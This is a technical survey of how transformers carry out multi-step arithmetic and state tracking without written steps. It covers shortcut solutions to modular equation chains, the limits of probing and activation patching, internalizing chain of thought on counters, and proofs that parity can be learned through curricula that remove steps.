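An accuracy score does not show how a model reached its answers. A model that answers directly may work through the steps in its hidden states, or it may have found a shortcut, a way of computing the answer that does not follow the steps and may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Chains of short equations make the two easier to tell apart than word problems do, because every intermediate value is known and researchers can change one part of the problem at a time. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from random weights on chains like this one:

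a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

The three steps give 8, 5 and 9. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 22 and each stays a single token. The training data contained all one-step problems and 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps, as questions and answers with no CoT. Lin and colleagues excluded from the test set any problem whose opening steps matched a training problem, so that the network could not recall an intermediate result.

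### Statements in the order of calculation

When every problem listed its statements in the order of calculation, the network got 100% on test problems of up to five steps, 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step problems. The six- and seven-step problems were longer than any in its training data. The training set included easy short problems, as did the mixed-length data that made answer-only multiplication work, and this may be part of why training on answers alone succeeded.

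To find out how the network did this, Lin and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the network on a problem and on a slightly altered copy, then inserted some of the copy's hidden states into the original run and measured how far the score of the correct answer fell. Each patch covered two neighbouring layers at two neighbouring tokens. When the copy differed in the first number, the patches that mattered were mostly at the end of each statement, in deeper layers for each successive statement. A network would produce this diagonal pattern if it finished one step, stored the result and used it a few layers later.

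A second test checked what the network stores there. In the chain a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, the value of d is 15. Changing the first two statements to a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10 gives a different a but the same d, while a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4 changes d to 9. From the third statement onwards, the patches had little effect when d stayed the same and a clear effect when it changed. So by that point, the hidden states carry the value of d and not the numbers that produced it.

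The network also passes these results from statement to statement. Each statement takes six tokens. When Lin and colleagues limited each token's attention to its own statement, accuracy on five-step problems collapsed. It recovered quickly once the attention window reached the end of the previous statement.

This network does carry out the steps, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Lin and colleagues still count its method as a kind of shortcut. When the statements are in a fixed order, the value the network needs always comes from the previous statement, so it can ignore the variable names.

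### Shuffled statements and subtracted variables

Lin and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on problems with statements in varying order, using up to five orders per template. When the test statements followed the order of calculation, this network got 100% on two steps, 87% on three, 57% on four, 43% on five and 23% on six. Changing the order of the test statements made little difference, with five-step accuracy at 38% in reverse order and 37% in random order.

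The number of statements that subtract a variable, as b = 3 − a does, mattered much more. The table shows accuracy on problems whose statements are in the order of calculation, with 100 problems per cell. Guessing would get about 4%.

| Steps | No subtracted variable | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

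The algebra shows why these statements are special. Any chain of this kind equals a sum of its numbers, each with a plus or minus sign:

answer = Σ (−1)^(f_i) · e_i · n_i (mod 23)

Here e_i is the sign in front of the number n_i in its own statement, and f_i is the number of later steps that subtract a variable. If no step subtracts a variable, every f_i is 0 and the network can add the numbers with their signs as written. The first example becomes 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, without computing a or b, and the sum is the same in any order. If the second statement is b = 3 − a instead, the signs of the 6 and the 2 flip, and the correct answer is −6 − 2 + 3 + 4 = −1, or 22 modulo 23. Adding the numbers with their signs as written gives 15. To get the signs right, the network has to determine, for each number, whether an odd or even number of later steps subtract a variable. In a shuffled problem, it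 must trace the variable names to find out which steps come later.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network adds up the numbers instead of following the steps. That fits the five-step results well. Each step after the first had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so 32% of five-step problems have no such step, and these problems account for most of the network's 43% accuracy. But a network that only added the numbers with their visible signs would do no better than guessing on problems with a subtracted variable, and this network solved 83% of the three-step problems of that kind. It must have learned something more, which works only on short chains.

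Patching supports the shortcut explanation, though Lin and colleagues ran this analysis on a different network, a pretrained 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, and mainly on three-step problems. When no statement subtracts a variable, only the number tokens and the final position affect the answer, in all three orders. When variables are subtracted, the subtracted variable's token also affects it. So the larger network uses the variable's value when the problem requires it.

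Larger networks and more data also reduce the failure. The next table gives accuracy on five-step problems with statements in the order of calculation, for networks trained on varying orders.

| Network | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers, random starting weights | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 5% |
| Same, 50,000 templates per length | 100% | 99% | 97% | 89% | 25% |
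| Same, 500,000 five-step templates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100% | 98% | 79% | 62% | 40% |

Lin and colleagues argue that more data doesn't fix the basic flaw, because it helps only on lengths the network has trained on. The last column also reflects how rare such problems are. Only one five-step template in 256 subtracts a variable at every possible step, so there are about 98 such problems in the original 25,000 and about 1,950 in the 500,000. Accuracy on them rose from 5% with the smaller set to 47% with the larger one. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since the network trained on statements in a fixed order handled subtracted variables almost as well as any others. However, that network could apply the same rule at every statement, whereas one trained on varying orders may have to learn many more patterns.

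Statement order can also matter. With three subtracted variables, the pretrained GPT-2 Medium in the second row got 97% when the statements were in the order of calculation and 6% when they were in reverse order.

### Large models told to answer at once

Lin and colleagues gave three-step chains to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B without further training, and told them to answer without writing any steps. As the number of subtracted variables rose, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30%, whatever the order of the statements. All four models did badly when both steps that could subtract a variable did so. GPT-4o did better on nine-step chains with no subtracted variables than on three-step chains with two.

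The pattern also appeared when the problems were phrased as stories about apples. With the statements in the order of calculation, GPT-4o scored 94% with no subtracted variable, 47% with one and 28% with two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98%, 79% and 35%.

Lin and colleagues infer from accuracy alone that large models probably rely on the same shortcut; they did not look inside these models. As with the small network, a model that only added visible signs would get nearly every problem with a subtracted variable wrong, so the 47% and 79% results suggest a mixture of methods. All four models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

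### Probing an internalized model and a prompted one

Neither the GPT-2 networks nor the large models had training in which written steps were gradually removed. One study does include such a model. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, compared Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to skip the steps, with the Mistral 7B model that Deng and colleagues had trained on GSM8K by stepwise internalization. The problems looked like this:

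E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, A = ?

Yu counts E = 8 as the first step, so this is a five-step problem. For each layer and each step, he trained a linear probe on 1,600 problems to predict the step's result from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and tested it on 400 others. All values lay between 0 and 19, so guessing would be right 5% of the time.

In the prompted Qwen model, probes could recover the starting value and the final answer in the later layers but hardly any of the intermediate results, especially in longer chains. In the internalized Mistral model, the results became readable one after another. The second result became readable at about layer 20 of 32 in three-step problems and layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the fourth and fifth results had still not appeared by the last layer.

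But the internalized model was much less accurate and more fragile. Yu also reversed the order of the statements and, in a separate test, divided every value by 10.

| Problem format | Mistral, 3 steps | Mistral, 4 steps | Mistral, 5 steps | Qwen, 3 steps | Qwen, 4 steps | Qwen, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 31.9% | 4.8% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 65.2% |
| Reversed | 13.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% | 89.0% | 41.9% | 14.9% |
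| Divided by 10 | 10.0% | 15.2% | 5.4% | 90.1% | 80.5% | 59.1% |

When the statements were reversed, the probes found only the starting value in Mistral. A reversed chain is harder for any model that reads left to right, because no variable has a known value until the last statement. The model then has to compute all the results in the final few tokens, while in the original order it can work out each one as it reads.

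Yu concludes that internalization makes a model calculate step by step and that prompting does not. The comparison cannot establish this, because the two models also differ in size, depth and general training, and Yu did not probe Mistral before internalization. Mistral had trained on word problems rather than bare equations, so its low scores partly reflect the unfamiliar format.

None of Yu's problems subtracts a variable, so a model can solve them all by adding the numbers with the signs shown, as in 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 = 9. This shortcut would explain how Qwen could answer correctly without computing the intermediate results, but not why reversing the statements cut its accuracy on five-step problems from 65% to 15%, since the sum is the same in any order. Lin and colleagues found that order had little effect in large models, but they tested only three-step chains, where Yu also found a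 small effect.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Yu treats a successful probe as evidence that the model calculated a value, and a failed one as evidence that it did not. In the single-author preprint *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) tested both assumptions.

A probe can miss a value that is present in a model's hidden state. Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in one digit, so any difference between their hidden states at the last token had to come from that digit. A probe that could compare the copies identified the digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three of four models. An ordinary probe, which gets one prompt at a time, identified it only 12% to 27% of the time, and at most 52% after training on 45,000 questions.

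This problem is worst when the probe must work on new wording. When prompts differed only in their numbers, as Yu's nearly do, an ordinary probe found the digits almost perfectly. A more serious weakness of Yu's negative result is that he probed only one token. The GPT-2 network that Lin and colleagues trained on ordered chains stores its intermediate results at the ends of the statements, and Qwen might do the same.

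A successful probe doesn't prove that the network calculated the value either. If a hidden state holds a 6 and a 2 separately, a probe can learn to guess their sum better than chance even if the network never added them. Merin found that every input token he varied left a readable trace at the last token, including a number and a colour word from an irrelevant sentence. His remedy is to compare the probe's score with the best score obtainable from the separate inputs alone. A score above that limit shows that the network has combined the inputs, but not that it has calculated the value in question.

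A network may also hold a value it does not use. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which require the model to identify the country without naming it. Replacing the hidden state at the city's last token with the state for a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82% to 84% of cases. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 on, but replacing the state there at layers up to 20 had no effect on the answer.

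The same gap appears in a model that learned from written steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model on chains of multiplications and additions. On two-step chains, the intermediate result was readable in all six of the model's continuous vectors, but patching restored the correct answer only at the start of the sequence, not in the later vectors. With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable, even though the model had extra passes and a teacher that wrote out every step.

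To find out whether a model uses a value, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Merin used this method to test a claim in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and Kuribayashi, 2026) that models work out their answers while writing the steps, not when they read the question. He gave Qwen2.5-7B two-step problems of the same kind, in which a = k ± b and b is the sum or difference of two digits, and had it answer directly after three worked examples. It got 69% right. A probe at the last token of the prompt found b up to 58% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value, but replacing the whole hidden state at that token never changed the answer.

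Merin then paired problems with the same answer but different values of k and b, such as 5 + 2 and 3 + 4. If the model carries b forward after reading its equation, inserting the second problem's later hidden states into the first should combine 5 with 4 and give 9. He replaced the states at all five tokens between b's equation and the token that produces the answer, in every layer, and the combined answer appeared in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at the digit that differed between the two problems produced it in 88% to 90%. So the model uses the original digits late in the computation, rather than working out b and carrying it forward on its own. The digits' tokens stop mattering only after layer 23 of 28.

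In pairs with different answers, the same replacement gave the other problem's answer in 8% of cases, so the model may sometimes prepare part of the answer earlier. The late use of the digits is also consistent with the model using a memorized table that maps k and the two digits directly to an answer. Merin tested only one model, which had not been trained to drop written steps, on single-digit problems it had answered correctly.

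Nobody seems to have made the same replacements in a model trained by stepwise internalization, which would show whether the results Yu found in Mistral affect that model's answers. Nobody seems to have trained a network on shuffled chains with written steps and then gradually removed the steps, either. Lin and colleagues showed that answer-only training often fails on such chains, but the multiplication experiments give some reason to think that step-by-step supervision could lead the same network to a better solution.

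## Simulating counters and other small state machines

When no statement subtracts a variable, the chains that Lin and colleagues used come down to a running sum that wraps round at 23. A machine that keeps such a sum is a simple semiautomaton, which consists of a set of states, a set of inputs, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. The mod-n counter (C_n) has the states 0 to n − 1 and the rule

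q_t = (q_(t−1) + σ_t) mod n,

where σ_t is the input at step t and q_t is the state after it. Suppose a mod-5 counter starts at 0 and receives 3, 4, 1, 2. It passes through the states 3, 2, 3, 0, because 3 + 4 = 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and at the end 3 + 2 = 5 leaves 0.

The list of states serves as the chain of thought. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses semiautomata as a simple model of written reasoning because the rule never changes and each state depends only on the previous state and the newest input. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that a single transformer layer can therefore write the whole chain. Attention fetches the latest state and the matching input, and the feedforward module applies the rule. A network that skips the chain has to account for all T inputs at once.

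Tsilivis and colleagues also trained networks on S₃, a machine whose state is an arrangement of three objects. Each input leaves the arrangement alone, swaps two objects or shifts all three one place to the left. The order of the inputs matters, unlike in a counter, where only their total matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two objects and then shifting gives ACB, while shifting first and then swapping gives CBA.

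### Which states the training text keeps

Every training text begins with the T inputs and the starting state. The training regimes differ in which states come next, as the table shows for the mod-5 example.

| Training | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All states written | 3 2 3 0 | 3 2 3 0 | 3 2 3 0 | 3 2 3 0 |
| Removal from the left | 3 2 3 0 | 2 3 0 | 3 0 | 0 |
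| Removal from the right | 3 2 3 0 | 3 2 0 | 3 0 | 0 |
| Growing leaps ("inductive") | 3 2 3 0 | 2 0 | 3 | 0 |

Deng and colleagues removed multiplication steps from the left. The inductive curriculum, which is new, instead keeps every t-th state at stage t, so the network learns to advance two inputs at a time, then three, and so on. Some stages never reach the final state, such as stage 3 in the example, which stops after the third input.

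The main networks had 4 layers, an embedding size of 512 (the length of each hidden-state vector), 128 attention heads and a feedforward width of 2,048. Each counter run had 50,000 weight updates, each on 128 fresh sequences, for a total of 6.4 million sequences. The updates were split evenly between the stages, so a 25-step run had 2,000 updates for each removed state. The S₃ runs were four times as long. Memorizing was impossible at this length, since even a mod-3 counter has about 847 billion possible sequences of 25 inputs.

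### Results at 15, 20 and 25 steps

Tsilivis and colleagues count a run as a success if the network gets more than 95% of test problems right. Networks trained to write every state learned to simulate the machines, but networks trained on answers alone did not at any of the three lengths. Left removal often produced a network that answered directly and correctly, on S₃ as well as on counters.

In a separate comparison of removal orders on the mod-3, mod-5 and mod-7 counters, left removal succeeded about a third of the time at this size and right removal never did. With 30 runs per configuration, the one-third success rate has a margin of error of about ±17 points, but chance is unlikely to explain why right removal failed in every run on all three counters.

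Right removal also did much worse on multiplication, where it starts by deleting numbers that the final addition needs. That reason doesn't apply to a counter, because at stage t the network has to apply t inputs to a known state without writing the steps in between, whichever end the removal started from.

Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from their networks' absolute position embeddings, which are vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence. The feedforward module has the same weights at every position and must do both the one long jump and the remaining single steps, so it needs the position to tell them apart. Under left removal, the jump always happens at the starting state, in position T + 1. Under right removal, it moves one place at every stage, so the network has to keep relearning where to make it. The researchers offer this as an intuition and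 think other architectures may not show the same difference.

### Wide networks and deep ones

In 2023, Deng and colleagues pictured internalized reasoning as running "vertically" through the layers. If each layer does one step, a 25-layer network should suit a 25-step problem best. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this by spending the same number of weights on networks of different shapes. With about 20 million weights, they compared 4 layers with a feedforward width of 4,096, 10 layers with a width of 1,024, and 25 layers with a width of 512. They did the same at about 12 million and about 5 million weights. (Their appendix appears to swap the labels of the two smaller groups, because the listed dimensions give the opposite totals.)

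On the mod-7 counter at 25 steps, extra width raised the success rate more than extra depth, and the 25-layer networks did poorly. The mod-11 and mod-13 counters showed the same pattern. A 1-layer network learned the mod-3 counter through growing leaps, which worked better than left removal in shallow networks. This network was very wide, with an embedding size of 2,048, a feedforward width of 8,192 and 512 heads.

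Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that the network spreads the steps over its width instead of unrolling them through its layers. They infer this from success rates and did not trace the intermediate states inside the networks. The deepest networks were narrower, and since every head had four dimensions, they also had fewer attention heads. At 20 million weights, the 25-layer network had 86 heads, while the 4- and 10-layer networks had 128. In other runs on the mod-2 counter, more heads at a fixed embedding size consistently raised the success rate, so having fewer heads may explain some of the 25-layer networks' trouble. The comparison between 4 and 10 layers at 20 million weights is cleaner because the head counts match.

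The experiment tests which solutions training finds, and a deep network might be able to implement a step-by-step solution that this training doesn't find. But the result is evidence against the idea that a network needs about one layer per removed step.

### Combining steps in pairs

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2022) proved that a transformer can simulate T steps of any semiautomaton with a finite number of states in about log₂ T layers. For the mod-5 counter with inputs 3, 4, 1, 2, the first layer adds neighbouring pairs and takes remainders, so 3 + 4 gives 2 and 1 + 2 gives 3. The second layer adds those results in the same way to get the final state, 0. With 25 inputs, this takes five rounds of adding, as the number of partial results shrinks from 25 to 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1.

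The same method works when the order matters, but the network combines transitions instead of numbers. In S₃, "swap, then shift" is a rearrangement, and a layer can compute it without using the machine's starting arrangement. The next layer can then combine it with the rearrangement that follows. In general, each partial result is a table listing the end state for every possible starting state. The construction needs a feedforward width that grows with the square of the number of states.

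Liu and colleagues call any solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of steps, so a shortcut in their sense can be correct. Training can find such a shortcut. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, a 4-layer model learned to tell whether 16 chosen bits contained an odd or even number of ones, while training removed half of the remaining written steps at a time. Each layer learned to attend to the two partial results it had to combine.

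The pairwise scheme can't fully explain the small networks, because 4 layers of pairing cover at most 16 inputs and a single layer covers two. Counters have an even shallower solution. Attention takes weighted averages, so one layer can add up all the inputs, and the feedforward module then turns the total into a remainder. For 3, 4, 1, 2 the total is 10, which leaves 0 modulo 5. S₃ has no such simple total, but it also has a solution whose depth doesn't grow with T. Some larger machines, including one that tracks the order of five objects, probably have no such solution.

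Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 state machines on sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences. Individual runs were unstable, and some lost accuracy as training went on.

These networks succeeded without a removal schedule, where answer-only training failed, because they were trained to predict more than the final state. Liu and colleagues made the network give the state at every position of the input in a single pass, so its loss covered every intermediate state as well as the last one. The early positions are short, easy problems, much like the one-digit factors that made answer-only multiplication work. When they hid a random share of the state labels on the five-object machine, transformers could fail as the labels became sparser, while an LSTM did not. Answer-only training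 is sparser still, because it keeps only the last label.

### Accuracy on unusual inputs

The weakness of networks that count and then take a remainder is that the feedforward module has to learn the right remainder for each total from examples. Liu and colleagues tested this on parity, the mod-2 counter, with training sequences in which half the inputs were ones on average. Accuracy fell when they changed the share of ones in the test sequences and when the count of ones was rare in training. It fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training, and shifting the position numbers at random during training only partly fixed this. Transformers that wrote out the states, with attention biased towards recent tokens, stayed perfectly accurate when either the share of ones or the length changed.

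*On the “Induction Bias” in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) says that most of the evidence that transformers track states badly comes from failures of this kind, such as those on longer inputs.

Tsilivis and colleagues found the same weakness in networks that had learned by internalization. They drew the test inputs from a distribution in which large values are more likely. For the mod-5 counter, inputs average 3.2 in testing and 2 in training, so the total after 25 steps averages 80 instead of 50. The training total has a standard deviation of about 7, so 80 is more than four standard deviations above the training average. Only a handful of the 256,000 sequences in the last stage of training would reach a total that high.

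A network that writes out the states never has to handle the total. At each step, it adds a state from 0 to 4 to an input from 0 to 4, and all 25 combinations are common in training. Consistent with this, networks trained to write every state did about as well on the unusual inputs as on ordinary ones, while internalized networks were much less likely to pass. The pairwise scheme should also cope with large totals, since each layer takes a remainder, but a network with five layers of pairing could not handle more than 32 inputs. Different shallow solutions can therefore generalize badly in different ways.

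In the two runs that Tsilivis and colleagues plot over time, on the mod-3 and mod-4 counters, accuracy on unusual inputs got progressively worse during training as they removed more states. Deeper networks did better on these inputs for the mod-2 counter, but for the mod-3 and mod-5 counters the weakness remained even in 10-layer networks. Many runs ended with excellent accuracy on ordinary test problems but poor accuracy on unusual ones, so a standard test set would not have revealed the weakness.

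Their explanation is that removal forces the feedforward module to take remainders over more than two numbers, which it may not learn robustly from uniformly drawn sequences. They define internalization as giving the same output as the step-by-step process on every possible input, which these networks fail to do. They prove exact agreement for parity, but the proof fixes in advance the module that takes the remainder, so training cannot get that part wrong.

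Models trained to answer directly also have this problem, even though no steps were removed. *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on question-answer pairs for several compound tasks. The models were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of problems but failed badly when the test distribution changed, even with more than 10 million training examples. In internalization, by contrast, the network starts with a more general procedure and loses it. Something similar may have happened to Llama-3.2-3B, which improved on GSM8K and got worse on SVAMP after stepwise internalization, but in a word problem it is hard to check which intermediate quantity has gone out of range.

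### Counters of prime order

A counter's order, or number of states, affected how often internalization succeeded. Tsilivis and colleagues trained 4-layer networks on every counter from mod 3 to mod 17 at 25 steps and found noticeably lower success rates when the order was prime. The mod-11 and mod-13 counters were harder than mod 14, mod 15 and mod 16, which have more states. Widening the feedforward module from 256 to 2,048 generally raised success rates but helped the prime counters less. Order made little difference to networks trained on written states, which learned every counter, or to those trained on answers alone, which learned none.

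They link this to how compactly a transformer can represent each counter. A mod-15 counter can run as a mod-3 counter and a mod-5 counter side by side. To add 14 and 13, the network stores 14 as the remainders (2, 4) and 13 as (1, 3). Adding them gives (3, 7), or (0, 2) after taking remainders. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that each pair of remainders matches exactly one number from 0 to 14. Here that number is 12, which equals 27 modulo 15.

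The feedforward module then needs a width proportional to the sum of the order's prime-power factors, rather than to the order itself. That sum is 3 + 5 = 8 for order 15, 2 + 7 = 9 for order 14, and 13 for order 13, which is prime. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a transformer of this width with about log₂ T layers can simulate the counter exactly. They conjecture that transformers need fewer training examples to internalize counters with smaller representations.

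The conjecture does not explain why the mod-16 counter was easier than the mod-11 and mod-13 counters. The construction can't split 16 either, because it is a power of a single prime, and its sum is 16, larger than for 11 or 13. The networks also seem wide enough for the prime counters. With its exact constants, the construction needs a feedforward width of 58 for the mod-13 counter and 70 for mod 16, and the narrower of the two networks had 256. It also needs 5 layers at 25 steps, one more than these networks had, so they must be using a different method.

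Partial answers could explain the mod-16 result. A network that has learned only whether the total is odd or even can rule out half of the 16 possible answers, which lowers its loss. It can then learn the total modulo 4, and so on. The smaller counters within the mod-14 and mod-15 counters also provide partial answers. A prime counter contains no smaller counter, so the network has no such partial result to learn first. This would match the multiplication results, where the network stalled on sums for which a partial solution barely reduced the loss. No one seems to have tested this explanation on counters, though it would be easy to check whether networks learn the total modulo 2 before they learn it modulo 16.

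### A fixed mixture in place of a schedule

Stepwise removal needs a schedule, and on multiplication a schedule that moved too fast ruined the result. Tsilivis and colleagues tried replacing the schedule with a fixed training distribution. For each update, they picked one of the T stages at random and drew the whole batch from it, so the network trained on long chains, short chains and direct answers throughout. They used the same total number of sequences as in the curriculum runs.

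An added token after the starting state gives the length of the answer. In the mod-5 example, a 2 means the answer is the final state and an end marker, and a 5 means it is all four states and an end marker. Without this token, the input would not determine which version of the text the network should write, because the same question appears with every chain length.

With this mixture, one network could learn both to answer directly and to write out the full chain, so it does not need to see the stages in order. It seems enough for the training data to include easier versions of the problem, as it did for the multiplication networks that learned from mixed lengths. The removal smoothing that Deng and colleagues used was a much weaker mixture of the same kind.

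A network trained on the mixture can also still write out its steps when asked. When it wrote the full chain, it did better on unusual inputs than a network trained by the curriculum, whose later stages use shorter and shorter chains. Tsilivis and colleagues claim this advantage only for answers with the full chain, so their result does not show that the mixture makes direct answers less fragile.

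The test covers small machines with short chains. Nobody seems to have tried the mixture on 9 × 9-digit multiplication, where the steps take 246 tokens. If every chain length were equally likely, only one batch in 247 would train the model to answer directly. The mixture might then need weights that favour short chains, which would bring back some of the tuning it was meant to avoid.

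## Parity, where internalization can be proved to work

In parity, the mod-2 counter, every input affects the answer. In the k-parity problem only k of the n inputs count, and the learner has to find out which. Write each input b_i as +1 or −1 and call the secret set of positions S. The label is the product of the secret bits,

y = Π b_i, over all i in S,

which is −1 if an odd number of them are −1 and +1 otherwise. Each training example is a random string of n bits with its label, and S stays the same throughout.

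The networks that failed to learn counters or multiplication from answers alone might have succeeded with more training or a better optimizer. For parity, theorists can prove that a broad class of answer-only training methods fails and that training with intermediate steps succeeds.

### Why the answers give no direction

Suppose 16 bits are secret and a learner has found 15 of them. The last bit flips the label half the time, so the learner's predictions are right half the time, which is no better than chance. Any two different secret sets give labels that agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a nearly correct guess is no more accurate than any other wrong guess.

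For gradient descent, this means that the signal is missing. Let f be the model's output and g the derivative of f with respect to one weight. With the loss ½(y − f)², the average gradient for that weight is

E[f g] − E[y g],

and only the second term depends on S. Because different secret sets give uncorrelated labels, the squares of E[y g], added up over all possible sets, cannot exceed E[g²]. For a typical set, E[y g] is therefore at most about √E[g²] divided by the square root of the number of sets. With n = 30 and k = 16 there are 145 million sets, so the useful part of the gradient is about 1/12,000 of the typical size of g. With n = 100 and k = 50 it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, while the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning hold about seven digits.

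Kim and Suzuki's *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves a version of this for training on a finite number of examples, with k growing in proportion to n. It considers any training method that uses a polynomial number of gradients (at most some fixed power of n), each computed with a small error. Even with polynomially many examples, the trained model's squared error stays close to 1, the same as if it always answered 0. The result applies to any differentiable model whose gradients are not extremely large, not only to transformers.

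The theorem holds only when the small errors in the gradient are worst-case errors, and Kim and Suzuki point out that an earlier statement of the result wrongly allowed any errors of that size. Some other algorithms solve parity easily. With bits written as 0 and 1, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in n unknowns, and Gaussian elimination finds S from roughly n examples. In principle, a network trained with stochastic gradient descent can also solve parity in polynomial time. Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong, and Tsilivis and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm is known for that case.

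The difficulty also depends on the inputs being uniformly random. If each bit were −1 only 10% of the time and k = 16, every secret bit would have a covariance of about 0.013 with the label, and every other bit would have none. Tens of thousands of examples would be enough to detect the difference. Easier inputs would then help with parity, as one-digit factors did with multiplication.

### A solution that fits in one layer

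A single transformer layer can represent the solution, much as it can for a counter, by adding up only the secret bits and checking whether the total is odd. But training on answers alone provides almost no gradient towards weights that do this. Similarly, GPT-2 Small can represent a solution to 9 × 9-digit multiplication that answer-only training did not find, although nobody has proved that such training must fail there.

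Written steps help by splitting the search into small parts. With n = 30 and k = 16, a step that multiplies two secret bits has only 435 possible pairs to choose from, and each correct pair can be identified from the data without knowing the other 14 secret bits. Kim and Suzuki showed that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to write out such steps after a single gradient update, if training supplies the correct earlier steps. Their model still has to write the steps when it answers.

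### Removing one level of a tree at a time

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, published in May 2026, Yixiao Huang and colleagues extended this to a model that no longer writes the steps. They arrange the secret bits as the leaves of a binary tree, in which each node above the leaves is the product of the two below it. Suppose k = 8 and the secret bits are

−1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1.

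The products of the four pairs are −1, +1, +1, −1. Multiplying these in pairs gives −1 and −1, and the product of those is +1, the answer. The chain of thought lists these 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 values from the bottom of the tree to the top.

For k = 8, removing one token at a time, as Deng and colleagues did in 2024, would take seven stages. The new curriculum, Log-ICoT, removes a whole level of the tree at once, so it needs only log₂ k stages, or three. Each stage trains one more of the network's log₂ k layers.

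| Stage | Steps hidden | Steps shown | What the new layer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | the four products of two bits |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | the two products of four bits |
| 3 | 6 | 1 (the answer) | the product of all eight bits |

The saving grows with k. For 1,024 secret bits, there are 10 stages instead of 1,023.

According to the theorem, one gradient step per stage is enough if each stage uses a fresh batch of slightly more than n² examples (n^(2+ε) for some constant ε > 0). The trained network then computes the parity in a single forward pass, and both its error and the probability that training fails shrink towards zero as n grows.

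### How one gradient step finds the right pair

All attention weights start at zero, so each node begins by averaging every position it can see. Take a node m with value b_m in the lowest row of products. The gradient for the weight that links m to an input bit j contains the average, over the batch, of

b_m · b_i · b_j

for every input bit i. If i and j are the two bits that m multiplies, then b_m = b_i · b_j and this expression is 1 on every example. For all other combinations that matter here, it is +1 and −1 equally often, and its average over B examples is around 1/√B. About n of these small averages add up for each weight, so they stay well below 1 only if B is larger than n². This is where the batch size in the theorem comes from.

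The two correct weights therefore get a clear push, and all the others get only noise. The learning rate scales the push to a whole number, and the method then rounds every weight to the nearest integer, which sets the noisy ones back to zero. The node now gives half of its attention to each of its two bits. Their average is −1, 0 or 1, and the fixed function

φ(t) = −cos(πt)

turns −1 and 1 into +1, and 0 into −1, which is exactly the product of the two bits.

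This function is flat at all three points, so a small error in the average causes a much smaller error in the product, and errors do not build up from layer to layer. The flatness also makes the gradient on a trained layer almost zero, so rounding restores its weights after each later update. At stage 2, the first layer's hidden states contain the four products that the text no longer shows. The second layer must find two correct positions among those below it, which is the same problem the first layer solved, and the argument repeats up the tree.

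The guarantee holds only for sufficiently large n, and the constants in the proof can make that threshold very large. With ε = 1, the prescribed learning rate would leave about 65% of a node's attention on the wrong positions at n = 30, and the correct positions would consistently receive most of the attention only from around n = 10²⁹. A higher learning rate avoids this in practice. The theorem is better evidence of how the resources required grow with n than of how a particular small network will behave.

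Huang and colleagues tested the method on a network of that small size, with n = 30, k = 16 and 4 layers. They trained it with AdamW for 500 steps in each of the four stages, using a batch size of 500. The loss jumped whenever they hid another level, then quickly returned to nearly zero. The final network got 100% on 2,000 held-out examples after training on at most a million of the about one billion possible inputs. The paper doesn't report results for answer-only training or one-at-a-time removal, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the shorter curriculum reduces training.

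### What the network is given in advance

Training changes only the attention weights. The feedforward module is the fixed function φ, so the network never has to learn to multiply two bits. The matrices that move information between layers are also fixed. Attention depends only on the tokens' positions.

Two further choices build the shape of the tree into the network. An untrained node averages many random bits to a number close to 0, which φ turns into roughly −1 whatever the input. In an ordinary transformer, these nearly constant values would spread through the later layers and drown out the signal. Huang and colleagues prevent this with hand-set gates that let each layer write only at the positions of its own tree level. They also change the attention mask so that a node sees only positions from lower levels.

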